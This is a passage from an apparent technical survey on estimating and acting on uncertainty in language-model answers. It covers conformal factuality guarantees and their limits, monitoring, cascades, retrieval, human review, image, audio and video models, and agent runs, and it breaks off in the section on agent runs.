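If the labelled and new cases are exchangeable, the probability that the remaining text contains no false claim is at least 1 − α. An empty text would also satisfy this guarantee, so the number of claims kept matters as much as the guarantee itself.

| Questions | Answers with no false claim, before | After | Claims removed |
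|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | about 30% | 80% | about half |
| Google searches | 78% | 93% | about a quarter |
| Mathematics | 75% | 95% | about a tenth |

The last column is for gains of about 15 points on the searches and mathematics. The full gain on mathematics is slightly larger. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the method removed a birth date and three award nominations but kept the account of his career.

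Mohri and Hashimoto checked the guarantee by splitting each dataset in half 1,000 times, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. On average, the share of answers without a false claim closely matched the target, but it varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. A team that aims for 80% with as few labelled answers could easily get 71% or 89%.

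### Guarantees that hold only on average

A 90% guarantee can also hold overall while error rates differ widely between topics. Suppose 80% of questions are about well-known subjects, and 95% of the filtered answers to them are free of errors. The other 20% are about obscure subjects, and only 70% of the filtered answers to those are free of errors. The overall figure is 90%, but someone who asks only about obscure subjects gets a false claim in three answers out of ten.

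Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found this pattern in GPT-3.5-Turbo's biographies of 8,516 people. They allowed up to three false claims per biography, because a stricter rule would have removed too much text. With Mohri and Hashimoto's method, the failure rate depended on how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. The biographies were less reliable for people who probably appear less often in the training data.

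They solve this by letting the threshold depend on features of the question and requiring the target failure rate within each group that the developer names in advance. This produced accurate failure rates at every level of popularity, and kept more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) also replaces the single threshold with one that depends on the case, and reports better reliability within subgroups.

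No method can give a useful guarantee for every possible group without further assumptions about the data, so developers have to choose which groups to cover. Each group also needs enough labelled examples. If a group makes up 2% of questions, a random sample of 1,000 questions will contain about 20 from that group.

Even with good thresholds, strict guarantees can remove most of an answer's claims. On medical questions, a 90% guarantee of no false claims left only 24% of the original claims on average. Cherian and colleagues raised this to 39% by training a better combination of four claim scores. They also tried lowering the guarantee for each answer until about 70% of its claims could stay, which gave guarantees between 50% and 85%. For a question about the shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee removed nearly every claim, and lowering it to 63% kept nearly all of them.

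A 63% chance that medical advice contains no error is too low for most purposes, even if the figure is accurate. GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled the claims by comparing each one with a reference answer, which was often also written by a language model. The guarantee therefore covers agreement with GPT-3.5-Turbo's labels and does not account for errors in them.

### When topics, users or models change

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the labelled ones. If the share of obscure subjects in the earlier example rises from 20% to 50%, the rate of error-free answers drops from 90% to 82.5% with the same model and threshold. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists several other reasons why the assumption fails in deployed systems: users adapt their questions to earlier replies, search sources change, and companies update their models.

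A threshold set with one model can perform much worse on another. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) set thresholds with one model and applied them to another, using eight models and a target of 90%. When the same model was used for both steps, the average result was close to the target on all four datasets. The table shows two of these datasets.

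| Threshold set with | Most affected dataset | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 90.2% | 91.2% |
| Another model, average | 63.9% | 82.7% |
| Another model, worst case | 50.8% | 78.9% |

All eight models missed the target on both of these datasets when the threshold came from another model. Even on the most stable dataset, six of the eight missed it in the worst case. Swapping models may be a bigger change than a routine update, but a developer cannot know that in advance.

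Changing the questions or the source of the answers causes similar problems. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) used Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled data to set thresholds for filtering claims, then applied those thresholds to answers from a different source. The guarantee did not hold reliably.

The simplest protection is to repeat the test after every change to the model or prompt. Gradual changes are harder to notice, so Xie recommends running a statistical alarm on a regular measurement of the system's reliability. In one classical version, a reviewer checks a random selection of accepted answers. Each error adds 0.9 to a running total and each right answer subtracts 0.1, but the total never goes below zero. At an error rate of 5%, the total tends to stay near zero. At 20%, it rises by 0.1 per answer on average and reaches 5 after about 50 checks. Raising the total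 that triggers the alarm gives fewer false alarms but delays detection of a real change. After an alarm, the old guarantee no longer applies, and the developer needs fresh labels to set a new threshold.

### Updating the threshold in use

A system can also adjust its threshold continuously. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents ExAUL, a method that learns from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. ExAUL starts with a list of possible thresholds, all weighted equally. For each question, it picks a threshold at random in proportion to the weights, and the system answers if its confidence score reaches that threshold. ExAUL then reduces the weights of thresholds that would have led to bad outcomes.

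The size of the reduction depends on a loss. With a target error rate of 10% and a typical setting for 10,000 questions, the loss is 0 for a right answer, 0.99 for a wrong one and 0.11 for declining. As in Chow's rule, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is below a threshold, here about 11%.

One rating can update many thresholds at once. If an answer with a score of 0.7 gets a thumbs-down, the method penalises every threshold up to 0.7, because each would have let the answer through. If the system instead picked a threshold of 0.8 and declined to answer, it would also have declined with any other threshold above 0.7. With 100 possible thresholds, using this extra information makes the theoretical bound on the method's losses ten times tighter.

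Unlike conformal abstention, ExAUL controls the error rate among the questions the system answers, and it doesn't assume that the kinds of questions stay the same. Lee and colleagues prove that the number of errors above the target grows no faster than the square root of the number of questions, so 100 times as many questions makes the bound on these excess errors only ten times as large. The guarantee applies to the period as a whole, so the error rate can still exceed the target for a while after a sudden change. In tests with GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1, the method controlled the error rate both when the questions changed over time and when an adversary chose them.

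The ratings are likely to be the weak point in practice. People often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they may give a thumbs-up to a wrong answer that reads well. The method would then learn to accept more answers like it. Having someone who knows the subject regularly check a few accepted answers would show whether the ratings can be trusted.

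## What to do with a flagged answer

The simplest response to a flagged answer is to withhold it and tell the user that the system doesn't know. This suits questions where a mistake would do more harm than no answer. Models can also decline on their own. In *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026), models allowed to reply "unknown" to medical questions consistently did so when their confidence was low. But declining also discards right answers, more than half of them in the simulation by Yona and colleagues described earlier. Other responses take more time or money but can save some of those answers. The best choice depends on why the answer is doubtful.

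| Likely cause of doubt | Response | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The question has several readings | Ask the user, or answer and state the assumption | Asking takes the user's time |
| The model lacks a fact | Retrieve documents | Irrelevant passages can mislead the model |
| The question is too hard for the model | Pass it to a stronger model | The stronger model may also fail |
| The answer is easy to test, such as code | Run a tool or ask a second model | The check may miss some errors |
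| A mistake would be serious and nothing else settles it | Send it to an expert | Experts are slow and expensive |

A confidence score alone doesn't show why confidence is low, so the system needs other evidence. For example, if clarified versions of a question lead to different answers, the system can ask the user which version they meant. Models often fail to point out ambiguity unprompted. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models gave 471 answers to questions that left out necessary context. Only 27 (5.7%) stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context, and 52% of all 471 were wrong. It is less clear how much accuracy would improve if systems asked for clarification more often.

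### Retrieving documents

Retrieval means searching a collection of documents and adding the most relevant passages to the prompt. It can supply a missing fact, but it can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. *URAG* (2026) tested several retrieval methods with Llama-3.1-8B. One raised accuracy on scientific claims from 45% to 69%, while another lowered accuracy on coding questions from 88% to 28%. Retrieving only when the model's uncertainty is high might therefore be more accurate than always retrieving, and use less compute.

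Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026) tested this in *Beyond Self-Knowledge* with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 3,000 questions from six datasets. Each model gave a provisional answer and stated its confidence. If the confidence was below a threshold, the system retrieved up to five passages and the model answered again. The threshold was 0.9 for Claude. For the other two it was 1.0, so anything short of complete certainty triggered a search. The table shows F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, and the average cost per question.

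| When the system retrieves | F1 | Passages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.401 | 0 | 529 |
| Always | 0.467 | 5.0 | 1,202 |
| When confidence is low | 0.483 | 4.0 | 1,540 |

Selective retrieval had the highest F1 and used 20% fewer passages than always retrieving. But it used 28% more tokens, because the model first had to give a provisional answer to every question. Compared with always retrieving, F1 was significantly higher in two of 18 combinations of model and dataset and significantly lower in one.

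Some of the gain may not come from choosing when to search. On one dataset, GPT-5.5 retrieved passages for every question under both policies, yet its F1 was 0.015 higher under the selective one. That difference is almost as large as the average gain of 0.016, and different prompts or random variation could explain it. In a more direct test, low confidence only modestly predicted that retrieval would improve an answer (AUROC 0.63), perhaps partly because the documents don't always contain what the model is missing.

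Training the model to state its confidence more accurately may give a better trigger for retrieval. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model with a reward mathematically identical to RLCR's and retrieved documents when its confidence was low. On 2,500 questions, the model got 41.6% exactly right and retrieved for 48%. The baselines, which appear to use the same model without this training, got 25.9% right with no retrieval and 28.4% when they always retrieved.

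Better timing of retrieval probably explains only part of that improvement. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, accuracy rose from 29.2% without retrieval to 52.4% with the trained model, which retrieved documents for 25% of the questions. For timing to explain the whole rise, more than nine in ten of those retrievals would have had to correct a wrong answer. The training may also have improved the model's answers or its use of the documents.

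Neither method triggers a search when the model is confident in a false claim. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) avoids this by counting how often names appear in the model's training data. It retrieves documents when a question contains a rare name, or when the model's answer links two names that never occur together in the data. The drawback is that most companies don't publish their training data.

### Passing the question to a stronger model

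In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and the system passes the question to a more expensive model if the confidence score is low. If the cheap model costs 1 per question and the expensive one costs 10, escalating 30% of questions costs 4 per question on average. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) points out that savings shrink when the cheap model often fails. At these prices, a cascade that escalates 90% of questions costs as much as always using the expensive model.

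In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) tested cascades drawn from a pool of eight models on five benchmarks, using nine scores to decide when to escalate. For the same budget, cascades of two models were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate on average than the best single model. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model rarely helped and never added more than 0.43 points on average.

Escalating a flagged question to a more expensive model improves the answer only when the first model is wrong and the second is right. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, both models get 65 right, both get 15 wrong, only the cheap model gets 5 right, and only the expensive model gets 15 right. Always using the expensive model gives 80 right answers. Escalating only the cheap model's 30 errors, which would require a perfect flag, gives 85, but half of those escalations don't help because the expensive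 model is also wrong.

Real scores can waste even more, because they partly measure how hard a question is for any model. Bouchard simulated scores that all had an AUROC of 0.9 for the first model's answers. On mathematics problems, escalating by score beat escalating at random by 3.9 points when the scores reflected only whether the first model was right, but did 1.1 points worse than random when they mostly reflected difficulty shared by all the models. A developer should therefore test both how many of the first model's errors the flag catches and whether the second model does better on the flagged questions.

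Predicting failure before the first model answers avoids a failed attempt. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used a probe to do this on mathematics problems, and the cascade matched the stronger model's 91.2% accuracy at 17% lower cost.

### Checking the answer

A system can also keep the answer and check it, for example by running code against tests or asking a second model. If a wrong answer just leads to another attempt, the system needs two thresholds. It rejects answers below the lower one and accepts answers above the upper one, and checks only those in between. With the penalties used earlier, 10 for a wrong answer and 1 for a check, accepting has the lowest expected penalty when the answer's chance of being right is above 90%. If the penalty for rejecting a right answer is 4, rejecting is best below 25%, and checking is best between 25% and 90%.

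*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proves that using two thresholds is optimal when the scores are calibrated. It also presents a method that adjusts both thresholds during use and doesn't need calibrated scores. The method was tested on small Sudoku puzzles, where the model proposes one digit at a time and a single mistake can make the puzzle unsolvable.

| When the system runs the costly check | Puzzles solved | Checks per puzzle |
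|---|---|---|
| Never | 33.6% | 0 |
| Selectively, with a looser error target | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Selectively, with a stricter error target | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Always | 44.2% | 5.32 |

With the stricter target, the method achieved nearly the full benefit with 46% fewer checks. The reduction was smaller on hard mathematics problems, where the low-compute score was less decisive. The method solved 60% of those problems with 2 checks per problem, while checking every attempt solved 63.5% with 2.8.

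The method also checks a small random share of the answers it would otherwise accept or reject automatically. Without these checks, it could keep accepting wrong answers and never get the feedback needed to raise its threshold.

### Sending answers to a person

Human review is usually the slowest response, so the number of flagged answers matters. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the system flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. Reviewers then receive 80 + 180 = 260 answers, of which 31% are wrong. The other 740 contain 20 errors, a rate of 2.7%. At three minutes per answer, reviewing the flagged answers takes 13 hours, compared with 50 hours for all 1,000. Reviewing 260 randomly chosen answers would find only about 26 errors.

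If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, this flag requires an AUROC of about 0.88, which is above the usual range for factual questions. With an AUROC of 0.75, catching 80% of the errors would mean also flagging 46% of the right answers. Reviewers would then receive 490 answers, of which only 16% would be wrong.

A more accurate model also makes each review less productive. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, the original flag sends 212 to review, and 16 of those are wrong. Reviewers who find one mistake in every 13 answers may stop reading carefully.

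The calculation so far assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions each, along with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. The participants had degrees but didn't work in medicine, and they could follow links or search the web. Those who saw no uncertainty information accepted about half of the wrong answers and rejected about 18% of the right ones. At those rates, reviewers of the 260 flagged answers would miss about 40 errors and introduce about 32 new ones. With the 20 errors that the flag missed, the total would be about 92, compared with the original 100. Sending flagged answers to a person may therefore achieve little unless that person knows the subject.

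Educational assessment provides some evidence that flags can pick out the cases that need an expert. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested small Claude, GPT and Gemini models on scoring decisions. Their agreement with human scores was "almost perfect" on the decisions they did not flag but only "moderate" or "fair" on those they did. The flagged cases went to a larger model instead of a teacher. With Claude, this two-model system came close to the larger model's accuracy while escalating only 7% of decisions. With Gemini, it cut costs by 81% but was less accurate than the larger model, because the small model's confidence was poorly calibrated.

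According to a figure cited by Liu and colleagues, sending uncertain diagnoses to specialists could reduce diagnostic errors by up to 41%. A hospital would also need to know how many cases the specialists would have to review to achieve that reduction.

### Showing the uncertainty to the reader

Many systems have no reviewer, so the person who asked has to decide whether to trust the answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 122 people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' own confidence, computed from token probabilities, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, so the explanations conveyed little of the information in the models' probabilities.

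The models' usual wording is also a poor guide to whether an answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, about 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge, and hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.56.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", in explanations of different lengths. Readers trusted the hedged answers less. They also trusted longer explanations more, even though the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

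However, readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most readers lacked the knowledge to correct the model, so knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't help them find the right one. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

The wording of a hedge can matter. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. Their own experiment compared three displays of numerical uncertainty with no display.

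| What people saw | Their accuracy | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty information | 65.7% | 67.4% |
| One score for the whole answer | 61.7% | 65.7% |
| A score for each reasoning step | 64.6% | 66.9% |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 64.8% | 73.0% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Highlighting doubtful words made people agree with the model more often, although it was meant to encourage caution. When people saw a score for each reasoning step, they searched the web less and opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw no scores. The researchers suggest that people may have used the scores to judge the answer instead of looking for outside evidence.

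The scores were often overconfident and the questions were hard, so better scores might have helped more. Even so, when a score is low, a system for the general public should probably retrieve a source or pass the question on before leaving the decision to the reader.

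## Flagging errors about images, audio and video

People also ask foundation models about X-rays, recordings and video clips. The answer is still text, so all the scores described so far can be computed for it. But researchers designed those scores for models that take only text as input, and a model that takes images, audio or video can also misidentify what is in them.

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images. A separate network, the image encoder, divides the picture into patches and turns them into visual tokens, which the language model processes before the words of the question. The model can err because the visual tokens lack the necessary detail or because it reasons badly about what they contain. It may also largely ignore the visual tokens and give the answer that its training text makes most likely.

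### Answers from habit

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of the time on pictures of familiar things with one detail changed, such as a chicken with three legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. The models identified and counted everything correctly in the unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, only 17% of their answers were right, and 76% matched the correct answer for the familiar version. For birds with an extra leg, accuracy was 1%. Removing the background raised overall accuracy by 21 points, so poor counting can't be the whole explanation. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and newer ones may do better.

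Suppose a model is shown the three-legged chicken and gives "two" a probability of 0.97, because it has learned from so many texts that chickens have two legs. The token-probability score is 0.97. If we sample ten answers, there is a 74% chance that all of them will be "two", which would make the semantic entropy 0. A correct answer could get the same two scores.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, found similar behaviour with medical images. They asked seven open models yes/no questions from three datasets (VQA-RAD, SLAKE and VQA-Med-2019), then repeated the questions with the image missing, blacked out or swapped for an unrelated one.

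| Image | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 76.2% | 87.1% | 10.9 |
| None | 54.4% | 79.0% | 24.6 |
| Black | 54.0% | 79.4% | 25.4 |
| Unrelated | 56.0% | 90.1% | 34.1 |

ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so these models were poorly calibrated even with the correct image. They were more confident with an unrelated image than with the correct one. Still, they used the images, since accuracy fell by more than 20 points without them. Their answers without an image matched their original answers 60% of the time, only modestly above the roughly 50% expected by chance.

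### Was the detail missing or unused?

A probe can help show whether a model failed to see something or failed to use what it saw. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that calls a red traffic light green. At each layer of the language model, they take the visual tokens covering the traffic light and use them to rank the words in the model's vocabulary. If "red" ranks above the other colours, that is evidence that the model has encoded the colour. A small classifier combines the results from all layers, and a similar probe checks for the object itself.

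They applied this to questions about colour, material and shape in more than 6,000 photographs. The right information was present in an estimated 84% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. After allowing for the probe's own mistakes, they estimated at least 77.5% and 61%. Increasing the model's attention to the object corrected errors twice as often when the probe had detected the right information as when it hadn't.

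This probe explains errors but can't flag them while the model is in use, because it needs the right answer and the object's location. *HALP* (2026) is more practical, and trains probes on several stages of a vision-language model to predict the risk of hallucination before the model writes anything.

### Adding noise to the image

Asking a model the same question ten times varies its random choice of words but leaves the picture unchanged. In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe a model that repeatedly called a bag a pouch. When they added slight noise to the picture, the model's answers varied between "pouch", "bag" and "pocket".

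Their method takes one answer to the original picture at temperature 0. It then makes ten copies of the picture, each with different random noise, and samples one answer to each at temperature 1. A program groups these answers by meaning, as for semantic entropy, and picks the most typical answer in each group. With w as a group's share of the answers and d as the distance in meaning between two typical answers,

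uncertainty = Σ w(i) × w(j) × d(i, j)

where the sum counts every pair of different groups in both orders. Suppose six answers mean "pouch", three mean "bag" and one means "pocket". If the distance is 0.4 between "pouch" and "bag" and 0.6 for the other two pairs, the uncertainty is 2 × (0.072 + 0.036 + 0.018) = 0.25. If all ten mean "pouch", it is 0.

An earlier method, VL-Uncertainty, changes the wording of the question as well as the picture. Ta and colleagues argue that the effect of the wording then masks the effect of the picture. They combined several wordings with several noisy pictures and grouped the resulting answers by meaning. With Qwen2.5-VL, on average, 54% of the answers in a group came from a single wording and 39% from a single picture, which suggests the answers depended more on the wording.

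The table gives AUROCs on A-OKVQA, a set of questions that require general knowledge as well as the picture. Plain semantic entropy, the method developed for text, is the baseline.

| Model | Stated confidence | Semantic entropy | VL-Uncertainty | Noise in the picture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.635 | 0.702 | 0.756 | 0.783 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.654 | 0.732 | 0.715 | 0.778 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 0.580 | 0.622 | 0.616 | 0.724 |
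| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.700 | 0.746 | 0.706 | 0.798 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.630 | 0.775 | 0.781 | 0.792 |

Most of the gain comes from the noise rather than the new formula. Adding noise to ordinary semantic entropy raised Qwen2.5-VL's AUROC from 0.702 to 0.761. On the altered pictures from Vo and colleagues' benchmark, the method reached an AUROC of 0.826 with Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 0.728 for semantic entropy.

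Part of the benefit of the noise may come from disturbing the model in general, rather than from testing how it sees the relevant object. In a further test on A-OKVQA, noise inside the objects mentioned in the question or answer gave an AUROC of 0.791. Noise everywhere except those objects still gave 0.752, compared with 0.711 for the same formula with Qwen2.5-VL and no noise.

### Comparing answers with and without the image

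Another way to detect an answer from habit is to measure how much the image contributed to it. Suppose a model says "yes" to a question about a scan with 95% confidence. If it would say "yes" with 90% confidence without the scan, the scan contributed little. If it would be at 50%, the scan made nearly all the difference. Log-odds express this as a number:

contribution of the image = ln(p(yes) ÷ p(no)) with the image − ln(p(yes) ÷ p(no)) without it

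This is 2.94 − 2.20 = 0.74 in the first case and 2.94 − 0 = 2.94 in the second, although the model's confidence is 95% in both.

Wu and colleagues built a score called counterfactual answer sensitivity around this idea. They compute nine numbers from how the model's probabilities change when the original image is removed or replaced with a black, noisy or blurred one. A logistic regression trained on labelled answers converts these numbers into a risk of error. The table gives averages over the seven models and three medical datasets.

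| Score | AUROC | Coverage at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.555 | 3.7% |
| P(True) | 0.616 | 20.5% |
| With and without the image | 0.736 | 31.9% |

The comparison favours the new score, because it learned from labelled answers to the same kinds of question and the other two didn't. Even so, semantic entropy did little better than guessing, and much worse than it does on text. The change in log-odds was the most useful signal, with an AUROC of 0.711 when the regression used only measures of that change. Checking only whether the answer stayed the same gave 0.538, perhaps because a model can often guess the right answer to an easy question without looking.

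The score has been tested only on yes/no questions, and the altered images can bias the answers. For example, a black image reduced the share of "yes" answers from 49% to 30%.

For longer medical answers, vision-amplified semantic entropy (VASE) compares how much the meaning of sampled answers varies for the original image and for altered copies of it, and gives extra weight to the difference. *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain* (2026) proposes a method for short answers that needs three passes through the model. By the paper's count, VASE needs at least 20 sampled answers.

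### Conformal sets for visual questions

Conformal prediction needs only a score for each possible answer, so it can produce sets of answers to visual questions as it does for text. *Data-Driven Calibration of Prediction Sets in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that such sets met their guarantee at every error rate tested and shrank as the permitted error rate rose. *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (2025) used conformal sets to compare 18 models on six datasets. Larger models did better, and results were worse on mathematics and reasoning.

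A set that contains both answers to a yes/no question about a scan gives a doctor no information. Because the guarantee holds only on average, a system can also meet it and still fail on every altered picture if such pictures are rare.

Adapting the model can break the guarantee. *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) studies models such as CLIP, which sort pictures into categories by matching them with descriptions. Developers usually adapt these models with some labelled pictures. If they use the same pictures to set the threshold, the model will tend to score better on them than on new ones, so the scores on the two sets are no longer exchangeable. Developers can avoid this by setting the threshold on a separate labelled set, as with text.

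### Whether the ranking from text holds

*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison on images. It covers 12 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on five benchmarks, and the uncertainty score that worked best depended on the length of the answer. The table shows computation relative to producing one answer. Kernel language entropy is a variant of semantic entropy that measures how similar answers are instead of sorting them into strict groups.

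| Score | Computation | Short answers | One sentence | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1× | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| P(True) | 2× | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Highest token entropy | 2× | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Semantic entropy | 11× | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| VL-Uncertainty | 11× | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| VASE | 6× | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Kernel language entropy | 11× | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

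As with text, token scores work well for short answers and repeated sampling is more useful for long ones. P(True) does better here than in Farquhar and colleagues' tests on text, where it was about nine points behind semantic entropy. With the largest models, P(True) was the best score for long answers, at 0.76 compared with 0.72 for kernel language entropy. The token entropy in the table comes from a second answer generated at temperature 1. Token entropy from the original answer, generated at temperature 0.1, reached only 0.62 on short answers, because a low temperature puts nearly all the probability on one token.

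The two scores that alter the image did about as well as plain semantic entropy, although VASE used half as many samples. Ta and colleagues reported much more encouraging results, but their method was not in this comparison. It would be worth testing that method independently before generating ten extra answers per question.

*VLM-UQBench* (2026) tested nine vision-language models and found that some uncertainty scores that seem effective may rely on answer length, as Santilli and colleagues found for text. When it altered the image or the question, changes in the scores only weakly tracked hallucinations.

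Seifi and colleagues found none of the methods good enough to recommend for safety-critical use. When up to 20% of the answers given could be wrong, kernel language entropy let the models answer 46% of questions on average. The models were right 61% of the time, so a method that ranked every correct answer above every wrong one would have let them answer roughly 76%.

### Audio and video

The evidence for sound is newer and thinner. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (Kuan, Huang and Lee, 2026), the first systematic study, tested three open models on six benchmarks of speech, music and other sounds. Semantic entropy and P(True) usually beat scores based on the probability of the whole answer. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on the general benchmark MMAU, the AUROC was 0.84 for semantic entropy, 0.82 for P(True) and 0.64 for whole-answer probability. The ranking was much less stable on questions about sounds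 that weren't in the recording and questions that the recording couldn't answer. With Audio Flamingo 3, P(True) scored 0.89 on unanswerable questions but 0.44 on absent sounds.

Grace and Wang (2026) report an apparent counterexample in *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*. Across four models and five multiple-choice benchmarks, the probability of the first token had a mean AUROC of 0.740, compared with 0.708 for the entropy of ten sampled answers. But the models gave the letter of their chosen option first, so that token contained the whole decision. When the models answered freely, without options, semantic entropy and the highest token entropy performed almost equally, at 0.697 and 0.694.

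They also compared each answer with the one the model gave when silence replaced the recording. The most consistent version of this score averaged 0.733, so overall it added nothing to the first-token probability. Asking the model whether the recording supported its answer gave erratic results, with an AUROC of 0.91 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.27 for Phi-4-multimodal on the benchmark with unanswerable questions.

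Video has received even less attention. *VideoHEDGE* (Riegler, 2026) extended semantic entropy and VASE to altered video clips, but tested them on a single football benchmark. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) compared the confidence of two models on a task where the answer options were either text or video. Both models had low accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B was much less certain when the options were video, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was overconfident with both types of options.

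In *Hallucination Risk Evaluation Framework for Question-Answering in Video-Language Models*, Ren and Chandra (2026) tested whether agreement between different models is a better sign of a reliable answer. On two new datasets, comparing three model families reduced the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all levels of coverage, by 14% and 18%. Showing one model four versions of the video, such as one with more frames or one in reverse order, reduced it by less than 2%. This fits the finding for text that a second model can expose errors the first repeats.

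Agreement between models is not a reliable sign that an answer is correct when the models tend to make the same mistakes. Ren and Chandra wrote 178 questions about videos in which something unexpected happens. All three models tested gave the same answer to 65% of the questions, and 85% of those shared answers were wrong. Increasing the number of frames from 8 to 16 barely changed accuracy.

A score that combines several models also needs testing on each new collection of videos. An early version by Ren and Chandra worked well on two new datasets but gained only 0.09% on a third, and made the ranking worse for one model. They now label about 1,000 questions from half of the new videos, and replace the model's own confidence only if the combined score is clearly better on those questions. In their final tests, they kept the model's own confidence in one of six cases because the combined score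 wasn't clearly better.

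## Why confidence in single steps does not give confidence in a whole agent run

An agent that books a flight may ask questions, read replies and query a database many times before it pays. The scores described so far can rate each step as they would a single answer. But the customer needs to know how likely the agent is to book the right flight, and the step scores don't combine into that probability in any simple way.

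### A run as a chain of actions and observations

Oh and colleagues describe a run using three kinds of variable. An action (A) is anything the agent does, such as asking for the customer's ID or searching for flights. An observation (O) is what the agent gets back, such as the customer's reply or a list of fares. The environment state (E) includes the log of the run so far, which the agent can read, and the contents of the booking system, which it can see only through its tools.

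The run starts with a task specification E₀ and the customer's request O₀. At each step, the agent chooses an action based on the previous state and observation. The state then changes, and the agent receives a new observation. Over T steps, the total uncertainty U is

U(run) = U(E₀, O₀) + Σ [ U(Aᵢ | Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁) + U(Oᵢ | Aᵢ, Eᵢ) ]

where the bar means "given" and the sum runs over steps 1 to T. If U is entropy, this equation is exact. The state adds no term of its own because the model assumes that the earlier state, observation and action determine it.

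A single answer is a run with one action and no tools, so the total uncertainty reduces to U(O₀) + U(A₁ | O₀). Most of the methods described earlier try to estimate the second term, the uncertainty of the answer given the question. Few of them measure the first term, the uncertainty of the question itself.

A run's total uncertainty measures how unpredictable the run is, not how likely it is to fail. Suppose a customer wants to fly on one of four dates, and the agent has no idea which. If the agent asks, the customer's reply carries 2 bits of uncertainty and the booking carries none. If the agent picks a date at random, the booking carries 2 bits instead. The total is the same, but the agent that asks always books the right date, while the agent that guesses is right 25% of the time.

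A useful uncertainty score therefore has to fall when the agent resolves a doubt by looking something up or asking, but Oh et al. point out that most methods for multi-step reasoning model only how doubt accumulates.

Uncertainty about an action can also be harmless. An agent that is equally likely to ask about the budget first or the date first has 1 bit of uncertainty, but either order works. Semantic entropy deals with a similar problem by grouping answers that mean the same thing. Lin and colleagues explain that actions are harder to group because two different database queries may return the same result, and the same call may return different results once the environment has changed. For most agent tasks, nobody has a list of all the action sequences that would work.

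### Why multiplying step scores fails

Another approach is to estimate each step's chance of success and multiply the estimates. If every step succeeds 99% of the time, this gives a 90% chance of getting through 10 steps without a failure, 61% for 50 steps and 37% for 100.

These figures are right only if the steps succeed or fail independently. With the same 99% success rate per step, 99% of 100-step runs would succeed if all the failures fell in the same 1% of runs, and none would succeed if each step failed in a different 1%.

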